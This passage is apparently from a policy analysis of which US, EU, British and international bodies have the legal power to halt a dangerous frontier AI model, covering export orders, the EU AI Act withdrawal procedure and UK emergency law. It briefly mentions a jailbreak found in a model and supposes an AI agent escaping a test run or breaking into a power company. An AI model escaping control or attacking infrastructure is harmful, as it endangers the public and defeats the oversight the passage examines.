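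Commerce therefore does not own the risk under the four-part test. It had a disputed power to act but no duty to monitor frontier models, and it learned of the jailbreak because Amazon's researchers happened to find it. Officials answered questions in Congress only after the order had ended.

Export law is also an awkward tool for stopping a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse Fable 5. The order would not have applied to an agent that escaped from a test run by American staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that such an order may even keep foreign researchers inside the company from fixing the problem. Because the export rules largely exempt published software, the department would find it harder to act against a model whose weights anyone can download.

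### Who holds what in Washington

Several federal bodies now have some part in overseeing frontier AI, but few of them could stop a model.

| Body | What it can do | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Require a licence for exports | Perhaps, for foreign users |
| CAISSI, the testing centre | Test models whose developers agree | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | No |
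| Justice Department | Prosecute, or sue for an injunction | Through a court, if the law applies |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Through a court or a settlement |
| Congress | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, set budgets, pass laws | Only by passing a law |

CAISSI, as the testing centre is now called, has the most relevant expertise but little else. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing safety reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

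In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could bring people who know about a danger closer to those with the influence to respond, and perhaps bring the centre more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute inconvenient findings. Without published reports, outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had.

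The Super Intelligence Force has more prominent members but no powers of its own. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, while Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times. The group's subjects include finance, energy, transport, water and biological threats. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

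The group's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials said the group would treat industry as the main manager of AI risks. Its work may continue beyond the 1 February 2027 deadline or move to an agency. The dispute over the June order suggests that existing authorities may be inadequate. If they are, the group would have to say so and ask Congress for more. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the group for lacking authorisation from Congress.

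The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has a narrower job. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it on 13 October to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters that misuse AI. According to ExecutiveGov, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, although they can skip this in an emergency. This settles who leads when several prosecutors pursue the same case, but the other federal bodies have not settled who leads when a model is dangerous. The task force mainly targets people who misuse AI. It also took over the staff and open matters of an earlier department group set up to challenge state AI laws, so it could weaken some of the few binding duties that developers have.

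The FTC might be able to do more. In September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can compel a company to hand over documents, and it can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. In a 2021 settlement over broken privacy promises, it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models built from customers' pictures. To stop a frontier model before it caused harm, the commission would probably have to show that the developer had misled people about its safety or was likely to cause them substantial injury, and nothing requires it to look for such a case.

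Congress will be more willing to ask questions from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They will lack the votes to overcome a presidential veto, so Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts hearings, subpoenas and budget fights instead of sweeping legislation. Committees could demand the evidence behind the June order and make CAISSI's funding conditional on publishing its results. Either step would improve accountability without giving a federal agency clearer power to stop a model.

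### The European Commission's powers

The EU has what the United States lacks, a law written for this purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A case that ends in a restriction would usually go through these steps:

1. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office a formal alert about a model.
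2. The Commission requests documents and information.
3. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office evaluates the model itself. It must first consult a board of member states, and it can ask for access to the source code.
4. The Commission gives the company its reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond. It can skip the waiting period in urgent cases.
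5. It asks the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
6. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The act doesn't clearly require all of these steps. Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concerns before it asks for measures to reduce a risk, but the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal. The Commission might therefore be able to go straight to a withdrawal in an emergency. Anthropic would have had more protection under this procedure than it had in June, when it received a letter without specific reasons on a Friday evening. But the procedure is slower, and ten working days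 would have covered most of the time the American order was in force.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted or recalled any general-purpose model, or fined a company over one, by early December. This doesn't show that it isn't using its powers, because four months is a short time and a dialogue with a company can stay private. But without a public case, nobody knows how quickly the Commission would act, or whether a company facing a fine would obey at once.

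National authorities supervise products built on the models. If a German company builds a medical chatbot on an American model, the German authority can have the chatbot withdrawn, but only the Commission can act against the model. When the same company makes the model and the product, the AI Office supervises both. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to answer, a deadline much better suited to a routine product inspection than to an attack in progress.

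A national regulator has also used an older law to stop an AI service. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on the data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Like Lutnick, the authority used a power meant for something else and acted without warning, but unlike him it published its reasons and then its conditions for lifting the order, so OpenAI knew what to fix and the public could judge whether the demands were reasonable.

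### Britain's indirect powers

No British body has a general power to halt an AI model, and the AI Security Institute can only test and advise. Several older laws might still allow a model to be taken out of use in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order a company to stop using personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. In October 2023 it sent Snap, the company behind Snapchat, a preliminary notice that could have forced it to suspend its AI chatbot in the UK. Snap revised its assessment of the risks to privacy, and the ICO closed the case the following year. But the ICO can use this power only if a company has breached data protection law, and a company whose model helps someone design a weapon may not have done so.

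Ministers can also block or undo some investments in AI companies on national security grounds, but only when someone acquires a stake or an asset. Their broadest option is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, it lets them make regulations on almost any subject that an act of Parliament could cover. They would have to show that the emergency had begun or was about to begin, and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. The government did not use these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

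An emergency power that requires a parliamentary vote at least has a forum, which the June letter lacked, but it becomes available only when the danger is close. If the developer and its servers were in California, a British order would also reach only the British market, and the Commission faces the same limit. Neither could make Anthropic stop running a model in the United States, whereas an American order cut off every European user from two models without a request from any European authority.

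### What international bodies can do

The UN's scientific panel, the OECD, the G7 and the network of national testing institutes can only advise. The UN Security Council can bind governments, but the United States and China can each veto its orders.

The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the United States announced after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. As announced, it lets either government warn the other or ask for an explanation, but does not authorise either to inspect the other's laboratories, test a model or have one switched off. Any order would have to come from the government that receives the warning, under its own law. China's rules on generative AI allow regulators to suspend a service that breaks them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could alert Washington within minutes,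 but American officials would then have to decide which of their agencies could make the developer stop it.
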